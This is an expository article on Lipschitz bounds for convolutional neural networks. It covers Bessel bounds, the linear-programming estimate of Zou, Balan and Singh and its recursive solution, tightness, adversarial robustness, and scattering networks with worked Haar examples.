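# Lipschitz bounds for feed-forward convolutional networks: the linear-programming estimate, its tightness and input robustness

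## Lipschitz constants, convolutional networks and Bessel bounds

A Lipschitz bound for a neural network is a proven limit on how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. Researchers compute such bounds mostly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2020) showed that a small linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) can give a Lipschitz bound for a whole network of this type. Its only inputs are each layer's Bessel bounds, a few numbers that measure how much the layer can amplify a signal.

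### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number c for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For f(x) = 3x + 1, the inputs 2 and 4 give the outputs 7 and 13, a distance of 6 against a distance of 2, and since every other pair gives the same ratio the constant is 3.

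The ratio usually varies from pair to pair. For f(x) = x² on inputs between 0 and 10, the ratio for a pair (x, y) is x + y. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 20, which the ratio approaches as both inputs approach 10. The local Lipschitz constant at an input is the largest ratio in a small neighbourhood of that input, and at 1 it is about 2. Someone who doesn't know the formula might try the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 7), find ratios of 3 and 11, and conclude that the constant is at least 11. The largest ratio found by sampling, called the measured ratio, is always a lower bound, because an untried pair may have a larger ratio. An upper bound needs a proof that covers all pairs. For this function, 25 is a correct but loose upper bound.

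Zou and colleagues prove that on a convex set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 255, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest local constant. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays feasible as networks grow. Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds instead. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, did this for a toy classifier with only two input numbers. The local constants at the training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and a calculation from the weights gave an upper bound of 389.1. Because there were only two dimensions, they could also cover the whole input square with a million sample points, and the largest local constant among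 these was 144.2. The lower bound was much the better estimate here, but it is still only an estimate, and the space of photographs is too large to cover with sample points.

### Convolutional networks

A color image enters a network as a stack of three grids, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights that slides across a channel. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how a layer combines filters. Each input channel has its own filter, and the layer adds the filtered channels to make one output channel, or feature map. Each additional feature map has its own set of filters. The next layer uses these maps as its input channels. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from earlier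 layers to later ones.

A stride of 2 moves the filter two pixels at a time, which is equivalent to moving it one pixel at a time and discarding every other result. Zero padding puts a border of zeros around the image so that the filter can reach the edges. Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window with its maximum or its average. The last layer is often fully connected, meaning that every output depends on every input, and it turns the feature maps into one score per class. Zou and colleagues focus on the layers before it, though their theory also covers it as a special case of convolution.

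Sliding a filter over an image is a linear operation, so it can be written as a matrix. For example, a 3×3 filter fits into a 4×4 image in four positions. If the image is written as a list of 16 numbers, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row contains the nine filter weights and seven zeros. Layers usually also add a fixed number (a bias) to each output, but subtracting the outputs for two inputs cancels the bias, so it doesn't affect distances.

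The network is nonlinear mainly because of the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which follows each convolution and sets negative numbers to zero. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Two positive numbers stay as far apart as they were, and two negative numbers both become zero. If the signs differ, the negative number moves up to zero, closer to the positive one. For example, 5 and −3 are 8 apart before the ReLU and 5 apart after it. Because this holds for every entry of a vector, the ReLU never increases Euclidean distance either, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Some other activation functions have slightly larger constants. Luo and colleagues list about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

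Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, make the same claim for max pooling. The claim holds when the windows do not overlap. When they do, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows, and a change in that pixel appears four times in the output, which doubles the Euclidean distance. An analysis of overlapping pooling has to count these copies.

### Convolution in the frequency domain

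Since the ReLU never increases distances, only the linear maps can. The operator norm of a linear map is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the largest singular value of the map's matrix. This norm is also the map's Lipschitz constant, since a linear map sends the difference of two inputs to the difference of their outputs.

For a convolutional layer with 16 input and 16 output channels, working on 64×64 images, that matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. This was the largest size that van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) could decompose directly in *LFA applied to CNNs*, and a matrix a quarter as wide took more than 400 seconds. Fourier analysis splits the problem into small ones.

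The pure wave e^(2πiωn) is a one-dimensional signal, where n counts the samples and ω is the frequency in cycles per sample. Shifting this wave by one sample multiplies it by the constant e^(−2πiω). Convolution with a filter g produces a weighted sum of shifted copies, so it multiplies the wave by a single complex number ĝ(ω), the filter's Fourier transform at that frequency. Every signal of finite energy is a superposition of such waves, and the filter acts on each of them separately, so convolution in space becomes multiplication in the frequency domain.

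A signal's energy is its squared length, and by Parseval's formula it is the same whether summed over samples or over frequencies. The filter multiplies the energy at each frequency by |ĝ(ω)|², so the total energy can grow by a factor of at most the largest value of |ĝ(ω)|². An input with nearly all its energy close to a frequency where |ĝ(ω)|² is largest comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

The filter (1, −1), which subtracts from each sample the one before it, shows how this works:

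- A wave of frequency ω comes out multiplied by 1 − e^(−2πiω).
- The squared size of that number is 2 − 2cos(2πω) = 4 sin²(πω).
- At ω = 0 the gain is 0: a constant signal has no differences and disappears.
- At ω = 1/2 the gain reaches its maximum of 4. The wave is then the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, and the filter turns it into 2, −2, 2, −2.

The Bessel bound of this filter, the largest factor by which it can multiply a signal's energy, is 4, so the filter's operator norm is √4 = 2. The filter only doubles the energy of random noise with equal energy at all frequencies, because 4 sin²(πω) averages 2. Even for one small filter, the worst-case energy gain is therefore twice the average.

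A layer with several channels has a matrix T̂(ω) at each frequency in place of a single number, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The Bessel bound is then the supremum over all frequencies of a squared operator norm:

B = sup over ω of ‖T̂(ω)‖²

One has to take the norm of the whole matrix, because adding up the bounds of the separate filters can give too large a value. Suppose a layer applies both (1, −1) and (1, 1) to the same signal. Each filter has a Bessel bound of 4, so adding the bounds gives 8. But the second filter's gain, 4 cos²(πω), is largest where the first filter's gain is zero, and the two gains add up to 4 at every frequency, so the layer's Bessel bound is 4. Zou and colleagues use three such bounds per layer, since a layer may output part of its signal and pass on the rest.

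When the filter (1, −1) has stride 2 instead of 1, it takes differences within separate pairs of samples, and its largest energy gain falls from 4 to 2. The stride-1 value is still a valid upper bound, but it is twice the true value. Skipping samples makes some frequencies indistinguishable, and Szegedy and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this by combining those frequencies in one wider matrix.

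Zero padding also makes the Fourier method for finite images inexact, because the method assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. Van Betteray and colleagues compared the singular values under both assumptions for layers with 16 channels. The values differed clearly on 4×4 inputs, and the difference shrank as the inputs grew. For the filter (1, −1) with a zero at each end of the signal, direct calculation gives an operator norm of 1.902 for four samples and 1.998 for 32. Taking the supremum over all frequencies cannot underestimate the norm, because a padded signal is an infinite signal that is zero outside the frame, so it cannot gain more energy than infinite signals can.

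### From layers to a network

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function follows another. If f has the constant a and g has the constant b, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ b · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b · a · ‖x − y‖.

Applying this layer by layer to a ReLU network gives the norm-product bound, in which the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' operator norms. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this bound conservative but arguably the most popular for large networks, because it takes so little computation.

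A two-filter example shows why the product of the layers' norms can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant. Let the filter (1, 1) follow (1, −1), with no ReLU between them. Each has operator norm 2, so the product is 4. Together they compute the difference between a sample and the one two places earlier, an operation with norm 2. The second filter cancels the alternating signal that the first amplifies most. The product would be exact only if each layer's most amplified output were also the input that the next layer amplifies most, and nothing in training ensures this. The ReLU makes the bound looser still. As Syed and Hu note, the product uses only the fact that the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and ignores that its slope always lies between 0 and 1. Replacing every ReLU with the absolute value, which has no flat part, would give the same product.

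The norm-product bound gets looser as depth increases. Fifty layers of norm 2 give a product of about 10¹⁵. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that the norm-product bound and the sampled lower bound were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

The linear program bounds squared distances, which often causes confusion. It returns a number L such that the squared output distance, summed over all the signals the network outputs, is at most L times the squared input distance. If L is 9, no output distance exceeds 3 times the input distance. Zou and colleagues call L a "Lipschitz bound" and √L a "Lipschitz constant", although √L is in general only an upper bound on the smallest valid constant. Bessel bounds are on the squared scale of L, and operator norms are on the scale of √L. For two layers with the filter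 (1, −1), the Bessel bounds multiply to 16 and the operator norms to 4, and both products express the same limit.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a natural input with a small change chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label, and succeeded with every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, labelled every altered photograph in one set as an ostrich. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

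The same paper used the operator norms of the layers to explain this instability, and so linked Lipschitz bounds to robustness. A small enough upper bound rules out adversarial examples within some distance of the input, called the certified radius, which also depends on how clearly the winning class leads. A large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, since the bound may be loose.

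In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and two classes, where the sign of a single score decides the label. They used the Fourier decomposition to show that, with high probability, the singular values of each layer lie between two fixed constants, regardless of image size. The norm-product bound therefore stays moderate. Even so, with probability at least 0.95, a single step of gradient descent flips the label. The step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d the number of its entries. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, √d is about 388. Such a small step is enough because the length of the input grows with √d while the score stays at a fixed order of magnitude, so the step is large relative to the score. The proof requires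 a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for the ReLU.

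## The linear program that bounds a whole network

The norm-product bound describes a chain in which every layer passes its whole output to the next, but many convolutional networks are not chains. In some, each layer sends part of its signal straight to the network's final representation as a feature output and passes only the rest to the next layer. Later layers cannot amplify these features, which a plain product of norms does not take into account. Zou and colleagues account for this by tracking the energy of the difference between two inputs through the network. Each layer can amplify that energy within limits set by its filters, and it divides the result between the features and the next layer. The linear program finds the division that puts the most energy into the features, and the energy of the difference between the two inputs' features cannot exceed this maximum.

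### Three Bessel bounds for each layer

Layer m convolves its input channels with its main filters, applies an activation function and passes the result, the hidden output, to layer m+1. It also convolves each input channel with one further filter, usually one that blurs the signal, and gives the result as a feature output.

At each frequency ω the main filters form a matrix T̂(ω), with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The release filters form a diagonal matrix Ψ̂(ω), because each of them acts on a single channel. The layer has three Bessel bounds, which differ only in the outputs they count:

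- B1 is the supremum over ω of the squared norm of T̂(ω) stacked on top of Ψ̂(ω). It limits the energy of the hidden and feature outputs together.
- B2 is the supremum of ‖T̂(ω)‖². It limits the energy of the hidden outputs.
- B3 is the supremum of ‖Ψ̂(ω)‖². It limits the energy of the feature outputs.

B1 is at least as large as either B2 or B3, since it counts more outputs. It is at most B2 + B3, since the total energy at any frequency is the energy passed on plus the energy released. It can be well below that sum, because the two energies may peak at different frequencies. Suppose a layer passes on its input filtered by (1, −1) and releases its input filtered by (1, 1). The gains of the filters add up to 4 at every frequency, and each reaches 4 where the other is 0, so B1, B2 and B3 are all 4.

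If a layer merges several channels into one, its Bessel bounds include a multiplier that depends on how many it merges. If a layer skips samples, its bounds are smaller in the theory for continuous signals, because compressing a one-dimensional signal by a factor D divides its energy by D. This reduction does not apply to pixel images, because a signal such as 1, 0, 1, 0 loses no energy when a layer drops every second sample. For images, Zou and colleagues therefore compute the bounds from the wider matrices that group indistinguishable frequencies. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Balan, Singh and Zou, 2017) handles signals that bypass a layer by inserting a filter that leaves them unchanged and so has a gain of 1 at every frequency.

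### The program

Let y_m be the energy of the difference that layer m passes on, and z_m the energy of the difference that it releases, both as multiples of the squared distance between the two inputs. The network has M layers, and the last one only releases. The program is to maximise

z_1 + z_2 + … + z_M

subject to these constraints, in which B1, B2 and B3 are the bounds of layer m:

- y_0 = 1
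- y_m + z_m ≤ B1 · y_(m−1), for m = 1 to M−1
- y_m ≤ B2 · y_(m−1), for m = 1 to M−1
- z_m ≤ B3 · y_(m−1), for m = 1 to M
- no y_m or z_m is negative.

The theorem is that the optimal value L is a squared Lipschitz bound for all the released features together. A maximum always exists because setting every variable after y_0 to zero satisfies the constraints, and each z_m is at most its own layer's B3 times the product of the B2 values of all earlier layers.

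For a network of five layers, the program has nine unknowns and thirteen inequalities. It depends on the weights only through the Bessel bounds, whereas LiPopt, a later method, builds much larger linear programs from the individual weights.

### Why the optimal value is a valid bound

The proof follows the difference between two arbitrary inputs through the network one layer at a time. Convolution is linear and any bias cancels, so before the activation function the difference between the two signals is the filters applied to the incoming difference. By Parseval's formula, the energy of this difference can be added up frequency by frequency. At frequency ω the incoming difference is a vector with one entry per channel, and the stacked matrix multiplies its squared length by at most B1. The total energy over all frequencies is therefore also multiplied by at most B1.

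The activation function then acts only on the hidden part. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so it cannot increase the energy of the difference, which gives y_m + z_m ≤ B1 · y_(m−1). Omitting the rows of Ψ̂(ω) from the same argument gives the inequality with B2, and omitting the rows of T̂(ω) instead gives the inequality with B3.

The hidden outputs of layer m are the inputs of layer m+1, so these inequalities form a chain from the input to the last layer. The energies produced by any real pair of inputs satisfy all the constraints, so their released total cannot exceed the program's maximum, and L is a valid bound for every pair. The bound may not be tight, because the constraints also allow energies that no pair of inputs to the actual network can produce, and the maximum may occur at one of those.

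The only property of the activation function that the proof uses is its Lipschitz constant. A constant above 1 causes little difficulty because, as Balan and colleagues point out, one can absorb the excess into the filters before the activation. For GELU, whose constant is about 1.13, this means multiplying T̂(ω) by 1.13, which raises B2 by a factor of about 1.28.

Squaring is harder to handle because its slope grows without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Balan and colleagues therefore assume that every input value is at most R in absolute value, and that the absolute weights of each filter sum to no more than the smaller of 1/(2R) and 1/√R. The 1/(2R) limit keeps every number that reaches the squaring step between −1/2 and 1/2, where the slope of x² is at most 1 in size, so squaring never increases a distance. The 1/√R limit keeps the squared values at or below R, so the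 next layer's inputs satisfy the same bound. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

### Solving the program by hand

Every inequality for layer m scales in proportion to the energy that enters the layer, so doubling that energy doubles the most that layers m to M can release. We can therefore summarize these layers by a single number, V_m, the most energy they can release for each unit of energy that enters layer m. V_1 is the optimal value L.

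For the last layer, V_M = B3. An earlier layer that receives one unit of energy passes on some amount y and releases some amount z. What it passes on will yield at most V_(m+1) per unit later. So V_m is the maximum of

z + V_(m+1) · y, subject to y + z ≤ B1, y ≤ B2 and z ≤ B3.

Suppose V_(m+1) is at least 1. A unit passed on then yields at least as much as a unit released now, and the best choice is to pass on as much as possible, y = B2, and to release what remains of the total, z = B1 − B2. The inequality B1 ≤ B2 + B3 guarantees that this remainder does not exceed B3. Suppose instead that V_(m+1) is below 1, so that the later layers would lose energy. The best choice is then to release as much as possible, z = B3, and to pass on y = B1 − B3, which the same inequality keeps within B2. Hence:

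- V_m = (B1 − B2) + B2 · V_(m+1) if V_(m+1) ≥ 1
- V_m = B3 + (B1 − B3) · V_(m+1) if V_(m+1) < 1

If the layer described above, whose three bounds are all 4, is followed by a last layer with B3 = 9, then V_2 = 9 and V_1 = 0 + 4 · 9 = 36, and in the worst case all the energy passes to the last layer. If the last layer has B3 = 1/4 instead, then V_1 = 4 + 0 · 1/4 = 4, and in the worst case the earlier layer releases all the energy immediately.

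The product V_(m+1) · y_m limits what the network can still release after layer m, and at each layer it falls by at least the amount released there. Engineers call such a quantity a storage function, and use it to show that a system cannot give out more energy than it has taken in. Balan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks with Applications to MRI Processing*, classes the theorem with methods of this type. One of his examples is a four-layer network. In the first three layers B1 is 2e^(−1/3), or about 1.433, while B2 and B3 are 1. The last layer has B3 = 1. The recursion gives

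V_4 = 1, V_3 = 0.433 + 1 = 1.433, V_2 = 0.433 + 1.433 = 1.866, V_1 = 0.433 + 1.866 = 2.299,

which agrees with the value of 2.2992 that Balan reports for the linear program. On the scale of distances, the outputs can move at most √2.299 ≈ 1.52 times as far as the inputs.

Zou and colleagues suggest solving the program with a general-purpose solver, such as the simplex method or an interior-point method. The recursion makes such solvers unnecessary because it takes only a few arithmetic operations per layer. Nearly all the computation is for the Bessel bounds. It requires a fast Fourier transform, which takes time proportional to N log N on a grid of N pixels, and then the largest singular value of a small matrix at each frequency. A layer with 16 input and 16 output channels on 64×64 images requires 4,096 matrices of size 16×16 for B2 (32×16 for B1) instead of one matrix with 65,536 rows.

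When only a layer's operator norm matters, power iteration takes even less computation. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. Syed and Hu give it as the efficient way to compute the norm-product bound. But its estimate approaches the norm from below, so a guaranteed bound needs a margin for the remaining error.

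### Two closed formulas

Zou and colleagues derive two formulas that give a squared bound without any optimisation. The product formula is

L ≤ the product over all layers of max(1, B1).

The sum formula, with the number of the layer in brackets, is

L ≤ B3(1) + B2(1) · B3(2) + B2(1) · B2(2) · B3(3) + …,

and continues to layer M. Each term is the most that one layer could release if every layer before it passed on as much as it can.

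Both formulas can exceed the program's optimal value and neither can fall below it. Zou and colleagues explain this by saying that the formulas restrict the variables to a subset of the feasible region, which has it backwards: the maximum over a subset can never be larger than the maximum over the whole. The formulas are looser because they drop constraints, which enlarges the region. The sum formula drops the joint limit y_m + z_m ≤ B1 · y_(m−1), so a layer may pass on its maximum and release its maximum at the same time, and the formula counts some energy twice. The product formula keeps the joint limit and drops the separate ones. A layer may then pass on its entire B1 even where B2 is smaller, and the recursion becomes

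V_m = B1 · max(1, V_(m+1)).

Replacing every layer's B1 with max(1, B1) turns the recursion into the product formula and can only raise the bound. Balan and colleagues had already proved a version that keeps B1 for the first layer and makes this replacement only in the later ones. Their formula is better because no energy can bypass the first layer, so if that layer shrinks every signal, the bound for the whole network should shrink too. This matters for AlexNet, whose first layer shrinks every signal.

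If B1 is at most 1 in every layer, the joint limit implies that z_m ≤ y_(m−1) − y_m. Summing over the layers cancels the intermediate y terms and leaves at most y_0 = 1, so L is at most 1. *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) proved this special case before the linear program was introduced, using the same telescoping sum. Its proof allows the filters, nonlinearities and pooling operations to vary from layer to layer, under a condition that prevents the layers from amplifying energy.

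How much looser the formulas' bounds are than the linear program's depends on the network's depth. In Balan's example, the product formula gives 2.943 and the linear program gives 2.299. The table extends this example by adding hidden layers with the same three bounds and keeping the same last layer.

| Hidden layers | Linear program | Sum formula | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.30 | 4 | 2.94 |
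| 10 | 5.33 | 11 | 36.5 |
| 20 | 9.66 | 21 | 1,334 |

Each extra layer adds 0.433 to the program's value but multiplies the product formula by 1.433. Because B2 is 1 in these networks, a layer can amplify energy only by releasing some of it from the network, and later layers do not amplify the released energy. The product formula grows faster because it applies every later layer's gain to that energy too.

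The product formula gives a tighter bound than the sum for the three-hidden-layer network, but by ten layers the sum is much tighter. Both bounds are valid, so someone who wants a formula instead of the recursion can compute both and keep the smaller.

### When hidden layers release no features

In an ordinary image classifier only the last layer releases anything. Each hidden layer then has B3 = 0 and B1 = B2, and there is nothing to divide. Both lines of the recursion become

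V_m = B2 · V_(m+1),

so L is the B3 of the last layer times the B2 of every hidden layer. The square root of this number is the product of the operator norms, which is the norm-product bound. AlexNet and GoogLeNet both belong to this class, and for them the program returns exactly what one would get by multiplying. Its advantage over the product is confined to networks that release features along the way.

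The sum formula agrees here because all its terms except the last are zero. The product formula agrees only if no layer has a Bessel bound below 1, a condition Zou and colleagues omit when they write that it agrees. For example, with two layers whose Bessel bounds are 1/4 and 9, the program gives 9/4 and the product formula gives 9.

The norm product is still used in practice. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) multiplies upper bounds on the norms of all layers but the last. The difference between two class scores depends on the last matrix only through the difference between the two corresponding rows, so for each pair of classes the certifier multiplies by the length of that row difference. This final factor is at most √2 times the norm of the whole matrix, and it can be much smaller when the two rows are similar.

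### Two senses of "tight"

Zou and colleagues call the program's value tight "subject to the knowledge of the three types of Bessel bounds", and then name several things that may prevent its tightness. These statements are consistent because the first is about all networks that share a set of Bessel bounds, while the second is about a particular network.

For the whole set of networks, L is the best possible value, because some network with exactly the given Bessel bounds attains it. One can build such a network with a single channel per layer and the identity σ(x) = x as its activation function, which the theorem allows since its Lipschitz constant is 1:

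1. Choose a narrow band of frequencies. Within it, give each hidden layer the gains that the recursion selected. If V_(m+1) is at least 1, the main filter multiplies energy by B2 and the release filter by B1 − B2. Otherwise the main filter multiplies it by B1 − B3 and the release filter by B3. The last layer's release filter has gain B3.
2. One of the two filters in a hidden layer may not yet reach its prescribed maximum. Let it do so in a second band, where the other filter has gain zero. The total gain there is B2 or B3, which is no more than B1, so all three bounds come out as required.
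3. Take two inputs whose difference has all its energy in the first band. Every layer is linear, so the difference stays in that band, and each layer splits the energy exactly as in the optimal solution. The released energy is L times the energy of the input difference.

Replacing the identity with the ReLU does not rule this out. If each layer adds a bias large enough to keep all its values positive for these two inputs, the ReLU leaves those values unchanged. Improving on L therefore requires more information about the network than the Bessel bounds alone.

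L can be far too large for a particular network. An example uses two linear networks, each with two layers and no features output from the first. One network applies the filter (1, −1) twice, and the other applies (1, −1) and then (1, 1). Both filters have a Bessel bound of 4, so the program returns 16 for both networks, which corresponds to a factor of 4 for distances.

In the network that applies (1, −1) twice, the energy gain at frequency ω is 16 sin⁴(πω), which reaches 16 at ω = 1/2, so the bound is exact. The combined filter (1, −2, 1) turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, which has this frequency, into one that alternates between 4 and −4. The other network, the mismatched pair described earlier, has operator norm 2 because its energy gain, 16 sin²(πω) cos²(πω) = 4 sin²(2πω), peaks at 4. The program returns the same value for both networks because a Bessel bound gives the maximum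 gain but not the frequency where it occurs.

Zou and colleagues list this mismatch and two other limits of the bound. First, most convolutional networks, apart from scattering networks defined on continuous signals, work on discrete samples, which the continuous theory does not describe exactly. Second, if the inputs come from a particular distribution, stability around those inputs may be what matters, and a worst case over all signals has little bearing on it.

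For a purely linear network, one could remove the mismatch by multiplying the layers' matrices at each frequency and taking the largest norm of the product. This fails with activation functions, because they move energy from one frequency to another. The filter (1, −1) turns the alternating signal into 2, −2, 2, −2, which the filter (1, 1) would cancel completely if it came next. A ReLU between the two filters changes the signal to 2, 0, 2, 0. Half of the remaining energy is then at frequency zero, where (1, 1) has its largest gain, so the output is 2, 2, 2, 2, which has four times the energy of the original signal.

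## Scattering networks, where the bound is exact

The linear program's bound on distances was twice the true Lipschitz constant for the mismatched pair of filters in the last example, but for a scattering network both are 1. A scattering network is a convolutional network whose designer fixes the filters in advance instead of learning them from data. Mallat constructed it in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) to obtain features of sounds and images that change little when the signal shifts or stretches slightly.

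### Wavelets, modulus and averaging

The filters are wavelets, short oscillations whose values average to zero. The designer starts with one wavelet ψ and stretches it by powers of two and, for images, rotates it to make the others. Each copy responds to one band of frequencies, and the widest copies cover the lowest bands. An averaging filter φ covers the frequencies below those. Its window is about 2^J wide, and the designer chooses J.

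Every layer treats each signal it receives in the same way. It smooths the signal with φ and releases the result as a feature output. It also convolves the signal with every wavelet, takes the modulus (absolute value) of each result and passes these on. A feature after two wavelets is therefore

||f ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ,

where ∗ stands for convolution.

Without the modulus, the deeper features would be close to zero, because a wavelet's output oscillates around zero and averaging cancels it. The modulus replaces the oscillation with its slowly varying envelope. If the input contains two waves in the same band, the envelope oscillates at the difference of their frequencies, which a wavelet in the next layer can respond to. Energy therefore moves to lower frequencies from layer to layer until the averaging filter passes it into the features. Mallat proved that, for suitable wavelets, the features'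 total energy equals the input's. He reports that little energy is left after three wavelets in audio and image applications, so these networks can be shallow.

### Why the bound is 1

Mallat requires the energy gains of the averaging filter and all the wavelets to add up to 1 at every frequency. Halving the filters (1, −1) and (1, 1) makes them meet this condition, because it reduces the sum of their energy gains from 4 to 1.

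The gains sum to the layer's total gain, so B1 is 1. At frequency zero every wavelet has gain 0, which leaves a gain of 1 for the averaging filter, so B3 is 1. At high frequencies the averaging filter's gain approaches 0 and the wavelets' combined gain approaches 1, so B2 is 1. Extra branches do not raise these bounds, because each signal has its own filters and never mixes with the others. The modulus has Lipschitz constant 1, since ||a| − |b|| is at most |a − b|.

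With these values the recursion gives V_m = 1 at every layer, and L = 1. Zou and colleagues point out that the product formula already gives this value, so the linear program has no advantage here.

The constant cannot be smaller than 1 either. The features have the same energy as the input, so the network preserves the distance between any signal f and the zero signal. The mismatch between layers that loosens the bound elsewhere does not loosen it here, because the bound can be attained without any layer amplifying its input.

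### The Haar example

Balan and colleagues work out a small one-dimensional case with the Haar wavelet, which is 1 on the first half of the unit interval and −1 on the second half. The network uses this wavelet and copies two and four times as wide, with heights reduced so that the area under the absolute value stays 1. The averaging filter has width 8. With three layers of wavelets and three branches per node, the network produces 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 signals and outputs a smoothed version of each.

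One way to bound this network is to treat each output separately. Convolution with a filter can multiply a signal's norm by at most the area under the filter's absolute value, which is 1 for every filter here. Each output therefore moves no further than the input, and adding up the squared distances for all 40 outputs gives a squared Lipschitz bound of 40. A fourth layer of wavelets would raise it to 121.

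This bound is too large for two reasons. First, the area overstates a Haar wavelet's largest energy gain, which is about 0.525. Using that figure for each wavelet reduces the bound from 40 to about 9. Second, the bound assumes that all the energy flows down every branch at once, which accounts for the remaining excess. *Covariance Scattering Transforms* (2025), which studies scattering networks with filters built from a covariance matrix, also bounds the effect of a perturbation path by path.

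The layer-wise bound avoids both problems, but it requires a proof that the gains add up to at most 1. Write sinc(ω) for sin(πω)/(πω), which is the size of the Fourier transform of a box of width 1, up to sign. The Haar wavelet's transform has size |sinc(ω/2) · sin(πω/2)|. The double-angle formula for the sine gives sinc(ω) = sinc(ω/2) · cos(πω/2). Squaring both and adding them gives

sinc²(ω/2) = sinc²(ω) + |ψ̂(ω)|².

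The wavelet's gain is therefore the difference sinc²(ω/2) − sinc²(ω). For the wider copies, 2ω and 4ω take the place of ω. When the three gains are added, the intermediate terms cancel and leave sinc²(ω/2) − sinc²(4ω). The averaging filter adds sinc²(8ω), so the layer's total gain is

sinc²(ω/2) − sinc²(4ω) + sinc²(8ω).

By the double-angle formula again, sinc²(8ω) is at most sinc²(4ω). The total is then at most sinc²(ω/2), which never exceeds 1, so L is at most 1. B2 is only about 0.95 in this network because it has no wavelets narrower than 1 to cover the high frequencies, but the recursion still gives (1 − 0.95) + 0.95 · 1 = 1.

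The first output alone gives the matching lower bound. It is the input smoothed by the averaging filter, which has gain 1 at frequency zero. Suppose two inputs differ by 1 over a stretch of length 800 and agree everywhere else, so their squared distance is 800. Averaging over a window of width 8 changes the difference only near the two ends of the stretch, and the squared distance between the first outputs is 800 − 8/3, or 99.7% of the original. Longer stretches bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

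### Other filters

The upper bound of 1 also holds for filters other than wavelets. In *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove it for random filters, learned filters and other designed families such as curvelets, which respond to curved edges, but their proof does not cover max pooling. To prevent energy from being amplified, the proof requires both B_n and B_n · L_n² · R_n² to be at most 1, where B_n is the Bessel bound of layer n, and L_n and R_n are the Lipschitz constants of its activation and pooling. Dividing the filters by a large enough number always satisfies this condition.

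The bound remains exact if the first output filter has gain 1 at some frequency, by the same argument as for the Haar network. Otherwise the true constant may be below 1. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory from continuous signals to sampled ones.

### Shifts and warps

A warp turns a signal f(x) into f(x − τ(x)), where the displacement τ(x) may vary from point to point. Two people's handwritten fives differ roughly in this way. Even a small warp can change the pixel values a lot. For example, shifting the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 by one sample gives its negative, which is at distance 2‖f‖ from the original. A Lipschitz constant of 1 then only guarantees that the features move by at most 2‖f‖, but two sets of features with norm at most ‖f‖ are never further apart than that.

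A deformation bound measures the size of the displacement instead of the change in pixel values. Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove one for signals with no frequencies above some limit R:

change in features ≤ C · R · (largest displacement) · ‖f‖.

The displacement must vary slowly from point to point, and C is the same for all networks that meet the required condition. The proof first shows that the warp changes the signal by at most the right-hand side of the inequality, then uses the fact that the network does not increase distances. The raw pixels therefore satisfy the same inequality, and the network contributes only a factor of 1.

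For a pure shift, C = 2π suffices. The right-hand side then reaches 2‖f‖ at a shift of 1/(πR), where the bound becomes uninformative. In an image with detail as fine as the pixels allow, R is half a cycle per pixel, so this shift is about 0.64 pixels. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for signals with a large R and point to separate results for images with sharp edges.

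Mallat's own deformation bound does not contain R. For features that pass through fewer than m wavelets, it is

change in features ≤ C · m · ‖f‖ · (2^(−J) · largest displacement + terms for uneven displacement).

The last terms depend on the first and second derivatives of τ, so they vanish for a pure shift, leaving only the term for the shift's length relative to the averaging window. Mallat also shows that uniformly stretching a one-dimensional signal by a small fraction s must change the features by at least s‖f‖/2, so a bound proportional to s is of the right order.

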